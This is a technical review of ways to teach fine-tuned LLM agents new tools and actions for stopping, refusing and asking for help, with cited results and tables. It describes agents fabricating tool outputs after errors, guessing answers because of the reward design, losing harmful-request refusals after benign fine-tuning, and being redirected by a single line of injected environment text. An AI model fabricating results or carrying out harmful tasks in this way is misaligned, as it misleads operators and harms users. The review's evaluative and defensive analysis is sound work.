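ToolCompass leaves the number of trials alone and changes how the model represents its calls. A language model first assigns each training tool to a function class, such as searching or deleting. During RL, a small added network turns the activations at the end of each call into a vector $z$ of length 1. Each class $k$ has an average direction $\mu_k$, and the added loss is $-\log p(k \mid z)$ for the correct class, where

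$$p(k \mid z) = \frac{e^{\mu_k \cdot z / \tau}}{\sum_j e^{\mu_j \cdot z / \tau}}$$

and $\tau$ is a fixed constant. This pulls calls with the same function together, whichever app they belong to, and another term pushes the classes apart. After training, the developers discard the extra network, so the agent runs no slower. The method adds less than 1 percent to training time.

Success on tasks that needed the unseen apps rose from 56.8 percent with RL alone to 64.8 percent for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, and from 61.2 to 70.0 percent for the nine-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's success on tasks with familiar apps also rose, from 58.3 to 70.6 percent. According to a judge model, useful trials per task rose from 10.5 to 12.6, while unproductive ones fell from 12.8 to 4.1.

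The two alternatives that the developers reran did poorly here. ToolMaster beat ordinary RL by less than a point on the unseen apps with both model sizes. Lv and colleagues' altered trajectories, adapted for RL, lowered the smaller model's success to 51.6 percent. Researchers may tune rival methods less carefully than their own, but these results suggest that a method that works in one sandbox may not work in another.

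The Amazon and Gmail tests mostly involve familiar functions in unfamiliar apps. *ToolCompass* also includes a harder test, on a different benchmark, with three whole classes of function missing from training. On a score that combines precise tool use with completed questions, the agent trained with ordinary RL got 56.7 and the one trained with the paper's method got 60.4. Both agents could evidently use functions they hadn't practiced. The paper doesn't report how the untuned Qwen models did on either benchmark, so it's unclear whether RL had weakened this ability.

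### Choosing tools by their descriptions

In most agents, a new tool's name has to compete with familiar names as text. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTool*, avoid this by matching embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They compute an embedding $e_k$ from each tool's name and description. When the agent needs a tool, it writes a reason for its choice and then produces an embedding $e'$ of its own. The probability of picking tool $k$ is

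$$p(k) = \frac{e^{-\gamma \lVert e' - e_k \rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma \lVert e' - e_j \rVert^2}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant, so the tools closest to $e'$ are the most likely choices. Developers can add a tool by computing one more embedding.

The agent still has to learn to produce a useful $e'$. Zou and colleagues built 200,000 example trajectories with written reasons for each choice and trained Qwen3-8B on them with SFT and RL. In the final stage, the agent attempted each question eight times, and training favored the attempts with the best tool choices, judged by the quality of the reasons and the correctness of the answers.

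The examples used 460 tools, and the test added 886 others. When the agent could choose only from the new tools, it scored 43.8 percent on HotpotQA, a set of search questions, compared with 45.1 percent with the full library. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 66.7 percent with only the new tools, compared with published scores of 66.7 and 68.8 percent with the full library.

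These small losses are encouraging, but they depend on what the new tools do. The library consists largely of code, search and image tools, so many of the 886 new tools may be close substitutes for tools in the training data. Zou and colleagues also found that when all the tools were available, successful attempts mostly used unseen ones. This is better evidence that the agent doesn't habitually choose familiar tools, although an agent picking at random would choose an unseen tool about two thirds of the time.

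The matching step probably doesn't account for most of the improvement. On HotpotQA, the untuned model scored 26.2 percent, SFT on the same data raised this to 34.3, and the best RL method without the final stage reached 43.6, 1.5 points below AutoTool. Zou and colleagues did not test the SFT or RL versions with unseen tools alone, so their results don't show whether embeddings help most when the tools change.

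### Repairing an agent at the step where it went wrong

The methods described so far prepare an agent for tools that developers might add. Liu and colleagues wanted to repair an existing agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, which underused the three new visual tools. They based their method, ToolAnchor, on the experiment in which a stronger model rewrote one step of a failed attempt.

In the first stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 use the same method to rewrite steps in Tongyi's failed attempts at a set of 3,000 text and visual search questions.

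In the second stage, Tongyi continues from the rewritten step. Liu and colleagues keep the step if at least one of three continuations succeeds and a judge model agrees that the rewrite helped. About 34 percent of the proposed rewrites pass the success check, and 32 percent pass both checks.

The judge therefore rejects only one in twenty of the successful proposals, which seems lenient. In the earlier experiment, 11 percent of failed visual attempts succeeded on a second try without any rewriting. At that rate, up to about 30 percent could succeed by chance within three tries, so some of the steps that pass both checks may have contributed little.

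In the last stage, Tongyi is fine-tuned on the verified steps with SFT. The loss covers only the rewritten thought and action, so training targets the steps where the agent's usual behavior had failed. RL with all eight tools follows, with a reward for correct final answers. The table gives success rates in percent on GAIA (general assistant tasks), BrowseComp (text search) and VDR-Bench (visual search).

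| Version of Tongyi | GAIA | BrowseComp | VDR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five original tools | 70.9 | 43.4 | 7.5 |
| Visual tools added, no retraining | 70.3 | 42.5 | 16.6 |
| Visual tools and RL only | 70.3 | 41.5 | 21.6 |
| Full ToolAnchor | 74.5 | 45.0 | 28.8 |

On visual search, the full method scored 12.2 points higher than adding the tools without retraining, or about 60 more correct answers out of 500. RL alone added five points, presumably because Tongyi already used the visual tools sometimes and RL could reward the attempts that worked. SFT alone also did worse than the full method, and SFT on unverified steps did especially badly on BrowseComp.

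On familiar tasks, the retrained model answered about seven more questions on GAIA and about five more on BrowseComp than the version without retraining. These gains are weak evidence of improvement but good evidence against a large loss. Some of the rewritten steps don't involve new tools, so the higher score on visual search could come partly from better research habits.

### Changing activations while the agent runs

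Wang and colleagues had found that adding a particular direction to a chat model's activations made tool calls more likely. Their remedy, ASA, uses this at run time and leaves the weights alone. A small classifier first decides which kind of tool the request concerns, and a probe estimates the probability that the request needs one. ASA then changes the activations $h$ at one layer, once per request:

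$$h' = h + g\,\alpha\,v$$

The vector $v$ combines a general direction for tool use with one for that kind of tool, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The value of $g$ is 1 if the probe predicts with confidence that a tool is needed, −1 if it predicts with confidence that none is, and 0 otherwise. All the added parts take up about 20 kilobytes.

The table shows the percentage of requests in which the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model called a tool. The LoRA version was trained with supervised fine-tuning on examples from the same task.

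| Method | Tool needed | No tool needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 11 | 15 |
| Prompt with worked examples | 21 | 27 |
| LoRA | 58 | 46 |
| ASA | 35 | 5 |

Worked examples and LoRA made the model call tools more often whether or not it needed them, while ASA made it more selective. ASA's selectivity depended on the probe. When Wang and colleagues always added the vector, the model called a tool for half the requests that didn't need one. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model went from making 44 percent of the necessary calls to making 72 percent.

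The extra calls were less accurate. The Qwen model named the right tool in 96 percent of its calls with the ordinary prompt but 74 percent with ASA. Wang and colleagues also stress that ASA can't give a model the ability to use tools if it doesn't already have it.

Plancraft's fine-tuned model apparently kept some of that ability, so it would be a natural candidate for ASA. But ASA chooses between calling a tool and answering directly, whereas a crafting agent chooses between actions at every step. A developer would need a vector that separates "search" from "move", and examples of when each is right. Fine-tuning may also make the necessary information harder to read from the activations than it is in a general chat model.

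### Leaving the model untuned

The simplest way to avoid the loss is not to fine-tune, though this may require a larger model. In Plancraft, the untuned Llama 70B with "search" beat the fine-tuned 8B model, but the untuned 8B version did not.

Qwen achieved its perfect score on ToolAlpaca with demonstrations in its prompt and no additional training. But each demonstration was a solution to the same request the model was handling. A working system would have to retrieve solutions to similar requests, which would probably help less.

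Retrieval also compares well with training as a way to give a model new facts. Shenfeld and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on natural disasters that happened after its training. With the right article in its prompt, the model got 91 percent of the answers completely right, against 89 percent after SDFT and 80 percent after SFT. On questions that used the facts indirectly, it scored 100 percent with retrieval, 98 percent after SDFT and 80 percent after SFT. However, the retriever in this test always found the right article. With retrieval, developers can also correct or replace a stored article without changing the model.

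Large general models do well with unfamiliar tools but are not clearly ahead of small trained ones. *ToolCompass* reports that on AppWorld tasks with unseen apps, GPT-5.5 solved 63.1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58.5 percent from a prompt alone. The four-billion-parameter ToolCompass agent, trained on AppWorld's other apps, solved 64.8 percent.

If an agent was trained with LoRA, software could also switch off the added matrices while the model decides whether to look something up, then switch them back on for the moves. None of these groups tried this compromise. The agent would have to process its history both with and without the added matrices, but developers could test the method on an existing agent without further training.

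### What each method needs and costs

| Method | What developers need | Main cost | Success on familiar tasks | Closest test of new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDFT | Expert demonstrations | Four times SFT's training time | Above SFT at 7B, below it at 3B | None |
| ToolMaster | A stronger model, tools that are safe to try | SFT, RL and trial calls in use | Well above SFT | Unseen toolsets |
| ToolCompass | Function labels, scored tasks | RL plus 1 percent | Above RL alone | Unseen apps beside known ones |
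| AutoTool | 200,000 trajectories, tool descriptions | SFT, RL and a ranking stage | Above SFT and RL | Unseen tools, alone and beside known ones |
| ToolAnchor | The new tools, stronger models | Test runs, SFT and RL for each expansion | About the same or slightly higher | New tools beside known ones |
| ASA | Access to activations, labeled requests | Very little | No comparable test | None |
| Untuned model | Good prompts or retrieval | Longer prompts, often a larger model | No gain from training | "Search" in Plancraft |

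Except for SDFT with a very small model, these methods preserved success on familiar tasks wherever researchers measured it, so that success is a poor basis for choosing among them. A developer who already has the new tool can use ToolAnchor, which has the most direct evidence of repairing an agent's use of added tools. However, it requires another round of training each time the toolset expands, and Liu and colleagues have demonstrated it with only one agent.

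For tools that don't exist yet, ToolCompass has the better-controlled evidence, because its developers compared it with the same RL training without the added loss. But its AppWorld tasks can't be solved without the unseen apps. An agent could do well on them and still, like Plancraft's model, fail to use a new tool when that tool is better than the actions it already knows but not required.

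## Actions for stopping, refusing and asking for help

Expert plans almost never show an agent giving up, refusing a request or asking for help, because developers usually keep only successful attempts and don't count an attempt that ends in "this can't be done" as a success. Some of the repair methods also leave out such examples. ToolAnchor keeps a rewritten step only if the agent goes on to succeed, so it would discard a step in which the agent rightly stopped.

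The people or companies that run an agent may also add such actions long after training. A shop might decide after a few months that its agent should hand angry customers over to staff. If the agent never does so, its success rate on ordinary tasks won't show the problem, just as success on solvable tasks didn't reveal that Plancraft's fine-tuned model never used "impossible".

### Questions without an answer

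Lv and colleagues tested refusal in their directory sandbox in two ways. They deleted necessary information from some questions, leaving requests such as "What is the adname for?", which asks for a district but names no place. For other questions, a necessary tool returned a fatal error and no other tool could replace it. In both cases, the agent was supposed to say that it couldn't answer. Another language model read each attempt and judged whether the agent had refused.

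The agent can refuse in this sandbox by writing a sentence in its final answer, so it doesn't need a new tool. The table shows how often, in percent, each version refused after a fatal error. The altered versions come from Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, in which dead ends are examples that end with a fatal error and a refusal.

| Version | Refused |
|---|---|
| Untuned | 12.2 |
| SFT, at four checkpoints | 0.0–0.3 |
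| SFT with renamed tools | 2.1 |
| SFT with unexpected feedback | 1.7 |
| SFT with dead ends | 99.2 |
| SFT with all three alterations | 99.6 |

The untuned model already refused too rarely, about one time in eight, and SFT cut that rate to nearly zero. When Lv and colleagues retrained the agent with a live driving-distance service, the SFT version again almost never refused.

The SFT version tends to continue as if the error had not occurred. In one attempt, the distance tool returns a message that it is unavailable, but the model's output states that itKused the tool and found a distance of 10,343.2 meters. When asked for the district of an unnamed place, the model calls no tool, but its output describes a lookup and gives the answer "adname".

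The RL version usually acknowledges the error but often invents an answer anyway. In one case it writes that the distance tool isn't available and proposes to assume 10,000 meters "for the sake of this exercise". When a question leaves out a latitude, it copies the other place's latitude to calculate the distance. It sometimes refuses correctly, but Lv and colleagues describe its refusals as limited too.

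The RL reward helps explain the guessing. It gave 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for the correct format, and every training question had an answer. A well-formatted refusal therefore scored 0.2, while a well-formatted guess with probability $p$ of being right scored $0.2 + 0.8p$ on average, which is never lower.

Training on dead ends raised the refusal rate to about 99 percent, but these examples closely resemble the test, since both involve a fatal error with no alternative tool. Lv and colleagues don't report whether the retrained model also refuses when the question lacks information. Training on recoverable errors hardly helped, so a model evidently doesn't learn when to stop by learning to work around failures.

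They also counted refusals only on unsolvable tasks, so an agent that refused everything would score 100 percent. The model with all three alterations can't have refused everything, because it answered about 79 percent of questions correctly in the test with a forbidden tool. But it could still have refused up to about a fifth of those questions, which would be far too many for most operators.

### Harmful requests after harmless training

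An agent may also need to refuse a task that it could complete. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on harmless agent tasks weakens such refusals. They trained chat models with SFT on ordinary web navigation or code tasks, then gave them harmful requests in the same kind of environment.

The web test has 63 harmful tasks, such as buying illegal goods or posting abuse, on imitation websites. The code test has 2,085, including deleting system files and sending out private data. The table shows percentages before and after fine-tuning. The harmless tasks come from separate benchmarks.

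| Model and domain | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2 → 22 | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5 → 17 | 27 → 54 | 3 → 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3 → 7 | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 72 → 72 | 43 → 66 | 15 → 3 |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 23 → 73 | 63 → 72 | 14 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 70 → 85 | 58 → 86 | 6 → 3 |
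| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41 → 70 | 30 → 42 | 40 → 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51 → 84 | 50 → 78 | 20 → 3 |

The web results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the untuned models could hardly operate websites, so part of the rise in harmful tasks completed is a gain in skill. Refusals fell from 20 tasks to 5 in Llama but rose slightly in the other two models. The web prompt also includes an instruction for the agent to try its best not to reject the user's demand, which probably kept refusals low even before fine-tuning.

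The code results are more convincing. Refusals fell in all five models, though only slightly in GPT-4o-mini. Llama completed the same share of harmless tasks after training as before, but its completion rate on harmful tasks rose by 23 percentage points. Greater skill could still explain some of that increase, because the harmless tasks are household chores in a text simulation, while the harmful ones involve files and networks.

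Not all harmless training weakens refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares many training sets on seven chat models. LoRA training on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusal in all 21 runs, and compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 points. Narrower task data mostly changed compliance by only a few points. Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA did.

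Hahm and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning on expert plans can weaken refusal, even though such plans look more like the narrow task data that this evidence suggests is fairly safe. Perhaps this is because the harmful requests in their tests had the same format as the training tasks. A model could keep refusing in a chat window but stop once its prompt contains a web page and a list of clicks. Operators should therefore test refusal in the agent's own environment.

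### Supplying the first words of a refusal

In Hahm and colleagues' experiments, every refusal by the untuned Llama on the harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". After fine-tuning, the model gave most of the probability at the start of its response to words that begin an action. The researchers then started each response with "I can't" and let the model continue. Nobody has reported a similar test for Plancraft's "search".

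The forced opening raised refusals of harmful web tasks from zero to 100 percent. (The model had refused a few of these tasks in the main comparison, so the figures vary somewhat between experiments.) The forced opening cut success on harmless web tasks by only about half, from 22.4 to 10.3 percent, which suggests that the model could still tell the two kinds of task apart to some extent. There was no such sign in the code domain, where completion of harmful tasks fell only from 63 to 48 percent, while success on harmless ones fell from 84 to 47 percent.

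Changing the model's activations, with a method similar to ASA, raised refusals on harmful web tasks from zero to 95.9 percent, but it can also make the model refuse harmless tasks. The paper's practical method uses another language model to propose opening sentences and keeps those that best preserve both refusal and ordinary success. These sentences raised refusal rates by an average of 68 points for web agents and 45 for code agents, and lowered success on harmless tasks by about 2 points. Like the "search" result, this is more consistent with training having made a response improbable than with training having erased it.

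### Whether models can learn when to ask

General chat models are often bad at asking for help even without further training. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five necessary details from each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task, for example, is to find the number of "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". The agent can get each detail by asking a simulated person a specific question.

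With all the details supplied, four leading models from early 2026 solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks within three tries. When they had to ask for missing details, they solved 5 to 39 percent. On the programming tasks, the best result was 9 percent. Some models rarely asked, while others asked questions too vague to get the missing detail. Trinh and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model with RL, rewarding it for asking about the right things without asking too much. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on.

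*Teaching Agents to Ask for Help*, a project page, describes a similar attempt with a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The agent works in simulated business software with about 35 functions and may consult GPT-5.1 up to three times per task. RL rewards it as follows:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completes the task alone | 2.0 |
| Tries, hits an error, asks, then completes it | 1.3 |
| Asks before trying anything | 0.8 |
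| Doesn't finish | 0.1 |
| Writes a malformed command | −1.0 |

At first, the expert was available in six of every eight attempts. As the model made fewer formatting mistakes, the developers reduced this to two in eight. Over 29 training steps, the share of completed attempts rose from 5.5 to 44.5 percent.

Much of that gain came from better formatting, as malformed attempts fell from 88 to 31 percent. Among well-formed attempts, completion rose from about 47 to 65 percent, though the expert was available less often. The model also had more trouble learning when to ask for help than learning to ask at all. In four out of five attempts that used the expert, the model asked before trying anything, despite the lower reward for doing so.

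The expert in this experiment had an unusual advantage because it had read the program that checks the agent's work. The page gives no results for the 29 tasks that the developers set aside for validation. Its figures for training without an expert are also inconsistent, since it reports 22 completions in the last step in one place and a peak of about five in another. The experiment shows that a four-billion-parameter model can learn to use an expert, but it is uncertain how much this improves the model's work.

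Asking for help has also worked for a small coding agent. In *SWE-Protégé*, Kon, Pradeep and colleagues (2026) trained one to consult a stronger model selectively but make all the decisions itself. According to *The Protege Pattern*, a blog post about the work, the seven-billion-parameter agent solved 42.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems; the earlier record for small models was 17.0 percent. The agent's score partly reflects the stronger model's advice, so it doesn't measure the small model's own skill.

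RL can also teach a model to ask for help less often. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) used a method that rewards each part of an attempt separately. Compared with ordinary RL, it reduced a seven-billion-parameter model's tool use by 53 percent on questions the model could answer from memory, and the model answered more of those questions correctly. *EAPO* goes further by using expert advice only during training, so that the finished model works alone. An operator who relies on a handover would want to avoid that outcome.

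In all of these projects, help was available during training. *YRC-Bench* is closer to the case of an action added later, because its agent has to learn when to yield control to an expert without interacting with that expert during training.

### Is a narrow repertoire safer?

Some operators want a constrained agent, although Dagan and colleagues worried that fine-tuning might constrain an agent too much. An agent that uses only a few kinds of action is easier to test and monitor. One that ignores unfamiliar tools is also less likely to spend money if someone leaves a payment tool in its prompt by mistake.

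A less likely action may still happen too often. Plancraft's fine-tuned model made 0.08 searches per attempt. If an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day used a deletion tool at that rate, it would make about 800 deletions a day.

The rate can also rise when the circumstances change. In one sandbox attempt, the SFT version called the familiar map tool, received an error message recommending an unfamiliar one, and called the new tool immediately. It didn't usually adapt this quickly, but the example shows that a single line of text from the environment can be enough to make it use a new tool. An attacker who controls a web page or a tool's replies could write such a line.

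Agents can also do a lot of harm using only the tools they were trained on. Hahm and colleagues' web agent shared a file of sensitive medical information by clicking an upload button, and their code agent deleted a system file that stores user accounts.

An exit action should work nearly every time the agent needs it, but fine-tuning on successful plans can make the agent use it far too rarely. The same applies to actions for reporting a suspicious request or handing a decision to a person. Fine-tuning can also make use of a forbidden tool rare, but such a tool should never run, so operators shouldn't treat the gain in predictability as a security measure, even if it may be worth having.

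### What software can enforce

A limit enforced in software holds however likely the model is to choose the blocked action. If the agent's environment contains no payment tool or payment credentials, the agent can't pay, whatever it writes. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) describes environments that define the tools and credentials a task requires "and nothing else".

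Software can also stop an agent that doesn't choose "impossible". Plancraft ends every attempt after 30 steps, and an operator can shut down the program that executes the agent's commands.

Asking for help can work the same way. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, leave this decision to a separate controller called ARIA. It can consult a stronger model before each new instruction, when progress stalls, and just before the agent delivers its answer. ARIA's only inputs are how far the task has got, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether the agent has already received advice. These combine into 24 situations, and ARIA learns from past outcomes which of them justify the cost of consulting the stronger model, while the language models stay unchanged.

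On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the cheaper model solved 18 percent alone and 48 percent with ARIA. The stronger model solved 62 percent alone, at about twice the cost of the combination. *R2V Agent* (2026) applies a similar idea to small models, estimating at every step whether the risk of failure is high enough to call a larger model.

A controller can respond to a visible error even if the agent ignores it. But it may miss a wrong assumption behind a well-executed plan, because nothing in the output looks like an error. The controller's advice also helps only if the agent acts on it. Sowietzki and colleagues used general models, whereas an agent trained only on successful plans might ignore advice in its prompt, as the sandbox's SFT version ignored error messages.

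### A check that operators can run

An operator can test an added action before relying on it. The first step is to give the model before and after fine-tuning the same prompt, with the action described exactly as it will appear in use.

The test needs both tasks that plainly require the action and tasks that don't. Matched pairs work well. To test "impossible", one version of a crafting task can include all the materials while the other lacks a key one. To test a handover, one customer request can fall within the agent's authority while an otherwise similar one exceeds it.

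Trinh and colleagues' screening is a good way to choose tasks for testing actions that get help. They kept a task only if reference models solved it at most 5 percent of the time without asking, and if at least one model solved it close to 90 percent of the time once it had all the missing details. For search tools, Kumar and colleagues ran the model on each question five times without tools and counted outside help as necessary if every attempt failed. The fine-tuned and untuned models may be able to answer different questions without tools, so an operator should run this check on both and compare them on questions where both need help.

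The operator then counts how often each model uses the action in each group. The untuned model may also be bad at using the action, as it was in the sandbox.

| Untuned model | Fine-tuned model | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it mostly when needed | Rarely uses it | Fine-tuning suppressed the action |
| Rarely uses it | Rarely uses it | The description is unclear, or the model was never good at this |
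| Uses it everywhere | Rarely uses it | Fine-tuning removed the overuse and the useful cases together |
| Uses it mostly when needed | Uses it everywhere | The training data contains too many refusals or requests for help |

If the fine-tuned model rarely uses the action, the operator can start the command and let the model finish it. If the model finishes it correctly, more examples or a software trigger could fix the problem. If not, the model also has to learn how to perform the action.

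The number of tasks limits what the check can show. If an agent doesn't use an action in any of 100 independent tasks, its true rate of use could still be as high as about 3 percent. Even that rate would be a clear failure if the action is an exit that the agent needed in all 100 tasks. But a tool that must never run could still run about 300 times in 10,000 tasks, so the operator should remove it from the environment.
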